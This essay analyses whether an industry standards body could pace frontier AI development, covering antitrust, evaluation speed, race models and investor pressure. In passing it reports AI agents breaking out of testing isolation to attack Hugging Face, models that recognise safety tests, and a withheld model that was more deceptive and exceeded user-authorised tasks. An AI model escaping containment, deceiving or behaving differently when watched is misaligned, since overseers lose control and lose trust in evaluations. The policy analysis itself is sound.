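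Both companies are willing to sign looser promises. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, they joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI at the end of September in a White House commitment to independent audits and "robust internal controls". As the title suggests, the commitment is not legally enforceable.

How much the outsiders matter depends on how far behind they are. In July, Perrigo put open-weight models, many of them Chinese, three to six months behind the best closed ones. xAI and Meta are harder to place. xAI has far fewer business customers than OpenAI or Anthropic in Ramp's data, but sales are a poor guide to a model's capability. Meta's probable absence from the first evaluations suggests that the founders consider its models less advanced than their own, though the founders are hardly impartial.

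A lead of three to six months over outsiders limits how much delay the members will accept. Hassabis's proposal of up to 30 days of testing before release could use up a sixth to a third of that lead. A developer that could train its next model during the testing would lose that time only once. Otherwise, a developer that released four models a year would lose four months a year, and outsiders that kept up their pace would catch it within nine to eighteen months.

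Outsiders also reduce what members gain by being careful. In the six-firm model without a race, a firm gives up $150 million by not cutting safety and gains $40 million for each other firm that doesn't cut it. The next table compares a member's position with its position if all six firms cut safety.

| Firms that join and stay careful | Gain or loss for each member |
|---|---|
| 6 | +$50 million |
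| 5 | +$10 million |
| 4 | −$30 million |
| 3 | −$70 million |

The members can therefore tolerate one outsider but not two. The arrangement could still pay for three founders if an accident at one cost each of the others more than $7.5 billion, instead of $4 billion. Losses that large are conceivable for the companies with the most capable models and the most customers, but the small effects of the Hugging Face breach do not suggest them.

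Open-weight developers would be hard to discipline even if they joined the Standards Authority, because a company can suspend a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall one that people have downloaded. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals to make cloud providers enforce AI rules and finds that they would miss open-weight models running elsewhere. Members of the Authority could cite competition from these models when they ask for gentler rules, although Ramp's data suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic have so far lost few American customers to them.

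### Why antitrust law limits the penalties

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, but weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Developers that test one another's models have a reasonable defence. If they agree to pause development when a model proves dangerous, their defence is weaker, because a court could see the pause as an agreement to restrict output.

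An agreement between companies is a greater danger to competition when those companies lead their market. If three small brokers among FINRA's 3,000 members agreed to delay a product, customers could easily go elsewhere. If the three leading AI developers did so, customers would have to wait or accept a less capable model.

Fear of the law may already have limited cooperation. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, but only ones they had already released. Felstead suggests that they may have been worried about regulators. Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), also warns about sharing commercially sensitive information, which would be hard to avoid if rivals inspected each other thoroughly.

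On September 18, four consumers brought a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, but they present these statements as a proposal and its acceptance, made by companies that knew the legal risk.

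The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages. If a court found that an illegal slowdown had cost subscribers $500 million, the companies would owe $1.5 billion. The suit may fail, but it gives the founders a reason to avoid the penalties most likely to deter a developer in a race. The founders can publish common standards or certify auditors with fairly little risk. If two of them ordered the third to hold back its best model, or jointly refused to do business with it, they would be restraining a competitor, which could also sue them. FINRA largely avoids this problem because its authority comes from Congress.

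The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already lets companies in a qualifying joint research project limit their liability to actual damages. The Act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it could help with joint testing but not with a pause. Felstead suggests that Congress add a temporary, reviewable exception for restrictions tied to a particular danger. Developers can also ask the Justice Department to review a plan before they carry it out. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that these existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

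A general exemption looks unlikely. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators tried to put one into the annual defence bill. AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for one, but the administration was critical, judging by the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies asking for safety rules and exemptions at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Thomas is less worried that safety rules would keep out competitors, because a company that can spend billions of dollars on a frontier model can afford to comply.

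Most antitrust specialists surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One respondent noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another doubted that agencies or courts should weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). In that case, the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

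### Which effect is stronger

A voluntary body with only three members can reach agreement more easily, but it also has more trouble punishing a member, and that probably matters more. The founders have shown that they can negotiate, and a competent staff could monitor them closely if they allowed it. But any of them could leave without losing much, and the other two might then have to abandon their own precautions to keep up.

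If membership were compulsory under a government supervisor, the small number of developers would instead be mostly an advantage, as Thomas expects. A developer could not avoid enforcement by resigning, and the supervisor could impose penalties that rivals cannot safely impose on one another.

The best evidence that the voluntary version can work would be a founding member delaying an important release after a bad report when it could have left instead. It would also be encouraging if xAI and Meta joined, or if the Justice Department approved a plan that let the Standards Authority hold back a member's model. If a founding member resigned after being criticised and lost no noticeable business, the threat of expulsion would be weak.

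## Whether enforcement can keep pace with changing AI systems

A law could stop developers from withdrawing from inspection, but inspectors would still have to recognise unsafe practice in systems that change every few months. This is why stable technology is one of the conditions, and AI seems to meet it poorly.

Inspectors can call a practice careless only if they know what careful practice looks like, which usually takes years of experience with similar equipment. Lessons from past accidents are useful only if future accidents resemble them. Inspectors also have to find a breach early enough to limit its effects. If they learn in March that a company skipped safety tests on a model it replaced in January, they can fine the company, but they can't undo any harm the model did or take back the lead the company gained. The six-firm model reduced all three problems to a lower chance of detection.

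### How stable nuclear power was

Lessons from an old accident remain useful when the equipment stays the same. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power and suffered no serious damage. The same kind of valve later stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there made the same mistake. They could have used the lesson from Davis-Besse almost unchanged.

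But American plants were less alike than this suggests. Four manufacturers supplied the reactors, which were mostly of two basic types, and various engineering firms designed the rest of each plant, often to suit the utility that ordered it. France, by contrast, built long series of nearly identical reactors. The American industry also changed while INPO was establishing itself. Plants already under construction kept opening, so the number of reactors grew from about 70 in 1979 to more than 100 in 1990, and the NRC ordered changes to equipment, control rooms and training at all of them.

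INPO could cope with this variety because it mostly judged how people ran the plants. Good maintenance, thorough training and clear communication in the control room look much the same whoever built the reactor. The industry also came to rely less on foreseeing each accident. Before Three Mile Island, operators in an emergency had to work out what had gone wrong and then find the matching procedure. Afterwards, plants adopted procedures that told operators how to respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, even if they did not know the cause.

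The nuclear case therefore supports a weaker condition than the usual one. INPO needed the work of running a plant to stay similar but could tolerate a fair amount of change in the machines. It also had plenty of warning of new designs because reactors took years to build.

### How fast the models change

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks later. That interval is short even for OpenAI, whose own record lists 13 models since GPT-3.5 in 2022, or roughly one every four months.

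INPO visited each site every two years. On that schedule, a lapse would go unseen for a year on average. A developer releasing a model every eleven weeks, OpenAI's recent pace, would release four or five more in that time. An AI body would do better to inspect each major release. Even if eight developers all kept up that pace, it would carry out about 38 inspections a year, not many more than INPO's 33 or so. Each inspection would have to be quicker, though, because INPO's evaluations take five or six weeks, about half the time between releases.

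The number of inspections is thus manageable, but keeping the tests useful is harder. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found this with the simulated company networks it uses to measure how well models can hack. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and also broke into a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had breached.

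AISI then spent five months working with a security firm to build Zero Energy, a much harder network with no way in deliberately included. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

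These results are a problem for anyone who wants to enforce a rule with such a test. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt, so Zero Energy went from too hard to too easy in one generation. AISI can still compare the newer models by time and cost, but no longer by whether they succeed. The results don't show what criminals could do with the public versions of the models, because AISI had switched off the safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

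The public also got the results late, though OpenAI may well have received them sooner. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13 and published its findings on December 1, about two weeks after the model went on sale.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, ran into similar limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100 percent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 percent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85 percent. The two models were almost level on evading detection, at 52 and 51 percent, so that test can still measure progress. Irregular also concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", but in AISI's tests it broke into a hardened network 11 times out of 11. Irregular and AISI probably meant different things by "hardened", and a regulator would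 have to decide which meaning counted before it could punish anyone.

#### Whether progress is speeding up

Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In November, OpenAI published this figure for its models, measured on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between) now falls by about 14 percent a year instead of 2 percent.

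This may not last. The forum commenter gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, so the jump could be delayed research and computing power arriving together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indexes of ability show no such jump, and that METR has suggested this is because models differ in how well they use long answers. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April.

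Inspectors would have trouble keeping up even if progress were steady, since OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra in about half the time it took to build Zero Energy. The disagreement matters more for enforcement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), whose job at METR is to measure AI models, warn in their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that this work is becoming more difficult.

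#### Models that can recognise a test

Safety tests are also becoming less reliable because some models seem to detect when they are being tested. METR's *Notes* describes a November study of 19 tests of whether models behave well and 36 of what they can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like bait.

This gives inspectors less reason to expect that good behaviour in tests will continue after release, though it doesn't prove that the models behave worse outside the tests. INPO faces a milder version of the problem because plant employees know when inspectors are visiting and may take more care. But its inspectors can also examine worn equipment and years of maintenance records, which look the same whether or not anyone is visiting. The closest equivalent for AI would be records of how a model behaved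 in ordinary use, which outside testers seldom have.

### Whether an industry body could keep up

Many supporters of industry bodies argue that if AI changes quickly, government is the wrong inspector. Thomas notes that rules designed for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4. The body he proposes could change its tests immediately, as FINRA can change minor rules.

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) makes the fullest case that government is slow to keep pace with AI, and gives two reasons. An agency must go through notices, comment periods and reviews that can take years, and its staff learn of new developments late because they don't work where those developments happen. European officials, for example, spent over a year drafting the AI Act on the assumption that each AI system would have a particular use. They had to rework the draft after ChatGPT, which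 people could use for almost anything, reached 100 million users in two months.

Joseph Hoefer, who works for a lobbying firm, agrees in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) that AI moves "on a different clock" from federal rulemaking. He would let a private body update the tests but give a federal supervisor the final say over binding rules.

They are probably right about speed. An industry body could rewrite a rule in weeks, and nothing in the evidence above suggests an agency could match it. But someone still has to know what the new rule should be. AISI needed five months to build a realistic network, not to get through comment periods, and its experts then misjudged how long the network would hold. An industry body would have faced the same work and could easily have made the same mistake.

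Mueller and Yoo reply, in effect, that insiders know more. They find it hard to imagine developers "being caught off guard" by advances they made themselves. The events of 2026 make this easier to imagine. OpenAI did not expect its agents to attack Hugging Face. When it assessed its next model, Astra, it could say only that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached OpenAI's most dangerous category of hacking ability. Insiders learn what a system can do before anyone else, but often only after they have built it.

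Mueller and Yoo also recognise the danger of writing standards too early. In the 1980s, the International Organization for Standardization planned a complete set of rules for computer networks before engineers had tested them. Many governments backed the rules, but they proved too complicated and lost to the protocols that now run the internet, whose designers insisted on seeing working software first. Mueller and Yoo quote a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards agency, that a standard written ahead of the science could be "counterproductive, or even technically incoherent".

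Safety standards are harder to improve by trial and error than network protocols. When a protocol fails, messages don't arrive and engineers notice at once. A bad standard for preventing catastrophes can look successful for years because catastrophes are rare. The ability to revise its rules every week doesn't give a body the "settled science of frontier assessment" that Nguyen and colleagues find missing, and its members could also use that ability to relax rules they find inconvenient.

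### Rules about results and rules about process

How much changes in AI systems affect enforcement depends on what the rules require. A result rule limits some measurement of the model, such as its score on a hacking test. A process rule requires the developer to take certain steps, such as reporting incidents, securing its models against theft or allowing time for outside testing.

A limit on pretraining loss is an example of a result rule. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not pass each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Suppose an industry body had adopted a simpler version in 2024, based on loss alone, and set the limit at the level of GPT-4o. OpenAI's later model o3 had roughly the same loss, so it would have complied. Yet Lorica (2026),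 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that o3 scored 149 on a scale of capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which the rule wouldn't have covered.

Even if an inspector had enforced this rule perfectly, it might not have slowed the progress it was meant to slow, and it could have made matters worse. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes OpenAI's data but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Lorica says one of Anthropic's concerns is that developers would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

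Thresholds based on computing power have also become outdated. California's SB 1047 would have regulated models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Within months of the governor's veto in 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with far less computing power.

A result rule can last longer if it describes an ability instead of a test score. Under OpenAI's own framework, a model's hacking ability is "Critical" if, among other possibilities, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. That definition made sense for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI placed one level lower, and it still makes sense for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical. But applying it requires new tests for almost every generation of models.

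Suppose a process rule required developers to give outside testers each model 30 days before its release, the longest period in Hassabis's plan. OpenAI would have had to hand over GPT-6 Astra by August 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra by about October 19. An inspector could check both dates without knowing what either model could do, and the rule would apply unchanged to the next model. Under this rule, AISI could have begun testing GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks earlier than it did.

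Such rules are easier to verify, as Thomas points out, but they can miss the danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during testing, so a rule about the month before release would not have stopped them. The testers might also spend their 30 days on a test that the model is certain to pass or certain to fail.

| Rule | What inspectors check | What happens with a new generation of models |
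|---|---|---|
| Limit on pretraining loss | A measurement | Developers can respect it and still build far more capable models |
| Maximum score on a fixed hacking test | A score | Every leading model may soon exceed it |
| Thirty days of outside testing | Two dates | The rule still works, but the testers need new tests |
| Prompt reporting of incidents | Logs and reports | The rule still works |
| Adequate security during testing | Whether the barriers would hold | The duty remains, but stronger models need stronger barriers |

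Process rules, such as those for security, can also be hard to enforce as AI systems change. Keeping test agents isolated will be good advice for any model. But OpenAI thought it had isolated its agents, and an inspector with a list of the usual precautions might have agreed. Whether a barrier is good enough depends on what the model behind it can do, which nobody can measure well.

Incident reporting keeps pace best with changing AI systems. A three-day deadline would have covered the Medicare breach in June whichever model was involved, but the Australian government heard about the breach only in September. Reports would also give inspectors some of the experience they now lack. Nuclear inspectors learned good practice largely by collecting examples of failures, and AI inspectors could do the same if AI agents keep escaping in similar ways from one model to the next.

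The developers have so far found it easier to agree on process. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that their September accord with the White House consists of promises about internal controls, audits and board oversight. But auditing such promises is close to working through the kind of checklist INPO avoids. INPO's inspectors can recognise a badly run plant because they have seen many well-run ones, and nobody has yet had a comparable chance to learn what a well-run AI developer looks like.

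## Whether the prize for winning outweighs the shared loss

INPO's member utilities could share engineers and tell each other about their mistakes because they rarely competed for customers. A utility that shut down a reactor for repairs didn't fall behind a rival. An AI developer that delays a model by a month gives its competitors time to catch up or pull ahead. If the first company to build a much more capable system would win nearly everything, developers might race even if they believed that a disaster would ruin them all.

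### A race in which disaster ruins everyone

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

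A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team succeeds, the losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team does not mind losing, and at *e* = 1 it finds losing as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that giving every team 0 amounts to assuming that a disaster hits them all equally, so in this model the teams share a fate completely.

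Suppose there are three teams, none of which knows any team's skill, including its own. Let *e* be 1 and µ be 2, so that the greatest possible skill is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution. If all three choose the same safety level *s*, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point. Winning is worth *s*, the probability that the team's AI works, and losing is worth nothing, so the team's expected payoff rises by *s*/2 points. But in the third of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now one point more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by a third of a point. Each team therefore gains by cutting safety until *s* has fallen to two-thirds.

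At that level, no team can gain by changing only its own safety, and there is a one-in-three chance of disaster. If all three teams took every precaution, each would have the same chance of winning with no risk of disaster, and its expected payoff would be 0.33 instead of 0.22.

The general rule for teams this ignorant is *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams. Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when each team knows its own skill, and when everyone knows everyone's. With µ at 2 and *e* at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

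| Teams | Nobody's skill is known | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 8 | 75% | 78% | 78% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters. Knowing where rivals stand also makes it more dangerous because the leading team then needs only to stay ahead of the second. It can take precautions if its lead is large, but almost none if the race is close.

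However, extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own skill and skill matters far more than risk-taking. With *e* at 0.5 and µ at 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

The size of the prize can matter more than the number of teams. If *e* falls from 1 to 0.5, so that losing is only half as bad as a disaster, three teams that know nobody's skill will take every precaution. They share the danger as fully as before, but they have less to gain by winning. In this model, a shared fate doesn't stop firms from racing if they care enough about who wins.

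The model leaves out much that could restrain real companies. In it, the teams race once, choose their level of safety once, and agree about the danger. Nobody can inspect a rival or punish it. Precautions always slow a team down, although in practice a more reliable AI system may also sell better.

### What later models change

Some later models drop the assumption that a disaster would harm every company. In *To regulate or not* (2019), companies that ignore safety move faster, but the risk falls only on them. Careful companies in such a race would have no need to police the others for their own protection.

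*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which two firms face a shared disaster but there is no point at which one of them wins. Each firm decides at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate slower than full speed. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

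When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is moderate, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. When it is high, the firms don't race indefinitely, because the leader stops at some distance ahead of safety research and waits for the research or its rival to catch up. Firms can therefore hold back out of self-interest, without a regulator, if they think the danger is great enough.

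Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 20 percent a year, and safety research moves half as fast as the firms do when racing. If both slowed to the pace of safety research, their profits would grow by 10 percent a year. They would gain from slowing down only if racing carried a yearly risk of disaster above about 10 percent. Few executives have publicly put the yearly risk that high. Dario Amodei's 2023 estimate of 10 to 25 percent was for the total risk, not for each year.

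Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that knowledge of capabilities is dangerous, but the two models make different assumptions. Armstrong's teams race only once and can respond to a rival only by cutting their own safety, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can observe a rival's actions and adjust their own. AI developers release models repeatedly, so the newer result probably fits them better, and it supports giving inspectors access to unreleased models.

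Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the prize from the shared danger. In the paper's model, three labs each decide how much computing power to spend on research between the point when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs take 18 months to get from one to the other and have a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4 percent. The figures for the race are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the results for the common rule are only as reliable as those assumptions.

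Gan then asks why labs would race that fast. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 0.083, on a scale where a 75 percent chance of catastrophe is 1.39. A lab that disliked waiting and ignored its rivals' losses, but did not care about winning, would wait the extra month for a reduction of only 0.0075. Gan attributes the gap between the two figures to competition for commercial leadership.

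That step assumes the labs believe in the danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12 percent, impatience and disregard for rivals' losses would explain the speed even if there were no contest. An executive who thinks the danger is that small might behave the same way as one who fears it but badly wants to win, so it is hard to tell how large the prize is from the speed of the race.

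Experiments can test how people behave when they know the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind drove them towards the unsafe choice. If executives react similarly, a developer just behind the leaders may be more dangerous than the leaders, and a standards body that covers only the leaders would leave it out.

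### Whether AI is winner-take-all

A contest is winner-take-all if the leader gains nearly all the reward. The best argument that AI is such a contest is that AI can speed up AI research. A company with a slightly better model could use it to build the next one faster, and its lead would grow with each generation. In a July joint statement reported by The Decoder, employees of the leading developers wrote that their companies believe they are on the verge of automating AI research.

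Under Gan's assumptions, a small lead could grow. Research gets ten times faster over the 18 months with the same computing power, so a lab covers half the distance in the first 15 months and the other half in the last three. A rival following the same path three months behind would start when the leader had covered about 4 percent of the distance, and would be only halfway when the leader finished.

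But the rival would still finish three months later. The contest is winner-take-all only if the leader can use those three months to keep the rival from ever catching up, for example by permanently winning most customers or by improving its own systems so quickly that the gap keeps widening. Nobody knows whether that is possible.

In today's market, followers catch up quickly. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the Minnesota Law Review, point out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the world's best model within the past two or three years. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a much better one that it had trained for just over $5 million. (That figure omits the research behind it, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge,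 but other companies can now copy the result without repeating the research.)

Researchers at Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, if a model costs $1 billion to train today, training an equally good one a year from now would cost about $350 million. Large increases in computing power also bring only modest improvements, so it is fairly cheap to come close to the leader.

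Goldstein and Salib also don't think a large customer base protects an AI company the way it protects a social network. Developers now improve models mostly by giving them hard problems in virtual environments, where user data matters little. Customers can also pay for several models at once, because each is good at different things. Competition has also driven prices down. OpenAI charged $10 per million units of input text for its best public model in January 2025, and $1.25 for a better one that August.

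Automated research could weaken some of these arguments. A follower six months behind has a nearly equal model today, but the same delay could leave it much further behind if research became ten times faster. Followers also learn from what leaders publish and sell, and a company whose systems did most of its research might publish less and keep its best models for itself. The past few years are therefore good evidence about the present market but weaker evidence about one in which AI does the research.

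Even a temporary lead can be worth enough to discourage a developer from delaying for safety. Suppose being ahead for six months brings a developer $10 billion in extra profit. A month's delay then costs it about $1.7 billion, close to the $2 billion that a safety cut was worth in the six-firm race. But a company can recover from losing a temporary lead, so it might accept a delay this year if it expected its rivals to do the same next year. No company would accept a delay that meant losing permanently.

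### What company leaders believe

Trout thinks it is "somewhat beside the point" whether company leaders' claims about artificial general intelligence are accurate. In his view, they are mostly rational people who believe that whoever wins will decide humanity's future, and they invest based on that belief.

Armstrong's model shows how much harm a mistaken belief could do. If three teams all think that losing is as bad as a disaster, they accept a one-in-three chance of disaster. If losing is really only half as bad, teams that knew this would have taken every precaution.

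Concern about safety can also make losing seem worse. An executive who thinks a rival would handle powerful AI recklessly has a strong reason to build it first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a version of this dilemma, in which a company that holds back may leave AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building it too fast is "reckless". For many years he resolved it by trying to win customers while building carefully.

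### Investors and losses

Developers also race because they need money. Trout reports that in early 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its latest annual revenue, Anthropic at about 30 times and xAI at about 800 times. OpenAI lost an estimated $5 billion in 2024 and spent roughly one and a half times its revenue on research and development. A company in that position has to persuade investors that it will lead a very large market, because it will soon need more of their money.

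The sums have since grown. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in September 2026, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If a delayed model led investors to value the company 1 percent lower, its owners would lose about $14 billion. In its leaked prospectus for a stock market listing, Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

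Sam Altman said OpenAI would put off its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Public shareholders might well press for faster growth, so the delay could give the company more freedom. But private investors who have just contributed $30 billion will want a return too. Anthropic may be under less pressure, since by September it had made a profit for two quarters in a row, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

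### Promises dropped and a model withheld

Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its safety guarantee for new models is strong evidence that competition weakens promises, because Anthropic gave competition as its reason and had done more than most developers to present itself as cautious. The decision is weaker evidence that Anthropic reduced its precautions, since a company can drop a guarantee and still do much of the same safety work.

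Thomas blames competition for OpenAI's shorter testing too. Shorter testing is not always worse, because automated tests can cover more in a day than people could in a week. A September report in the New York Times is more troubling. According to Basu, it revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

OpenAI then cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 28, 2026). A simple race model would not predict this decision. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users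 had authorised.

No law or industry body forced OpenAI to do this, and its rivals did not promise to wait. The company went without its planned model for roughly three to seven weeks, until it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The sacrifice was real but fairly small, and OpenAI's share of business customers in Ramp's data did not fall in October.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to withhold the model. Businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and after the Hugging Face breach another incident could have been very expensive. As Trout argues, competition encourages developers to fix faults that customers will notice. Withholding a visibly faulty model is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with one that customers loved but that carried a small risk of catastrophe.

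### The calls for pacing

In 2026 the developers began asking for help slowing down. In June Anthropic argued that everyone would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced AI. OpenAI argued that democratic governments should decide the rules, "not private companies acting alone" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement about automated research. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. The signatories asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing down if it became necessary, but did not ask for a pause. They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum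 grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position in the same terms.

Amodei went further on September 12, writing that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. In November, Amodei (2026) added a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess their risks and admit outside evaluators, and the government could block dangerous training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

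Critics suspect that calls for a slowdown are self-interested. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and a slowdown that applied equally to all would tend to preserve its lead. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that critics see such letters as attempts by established companies to keep newcomers out, but calls the charge unproven. The charge also doesn't explain well why companies that were behind Anthropic supported the idea.

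The calls are hard to interpret because both a sincere company and a purely selfish one could make them. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly. A lab that cares about humanity therefore has good reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone. But the common rule also maximises the labs' joint payoff and leaves their chances of winning the prize unchanged, so a lab that cares only about its owners would want it too, provided it believed in the danger.

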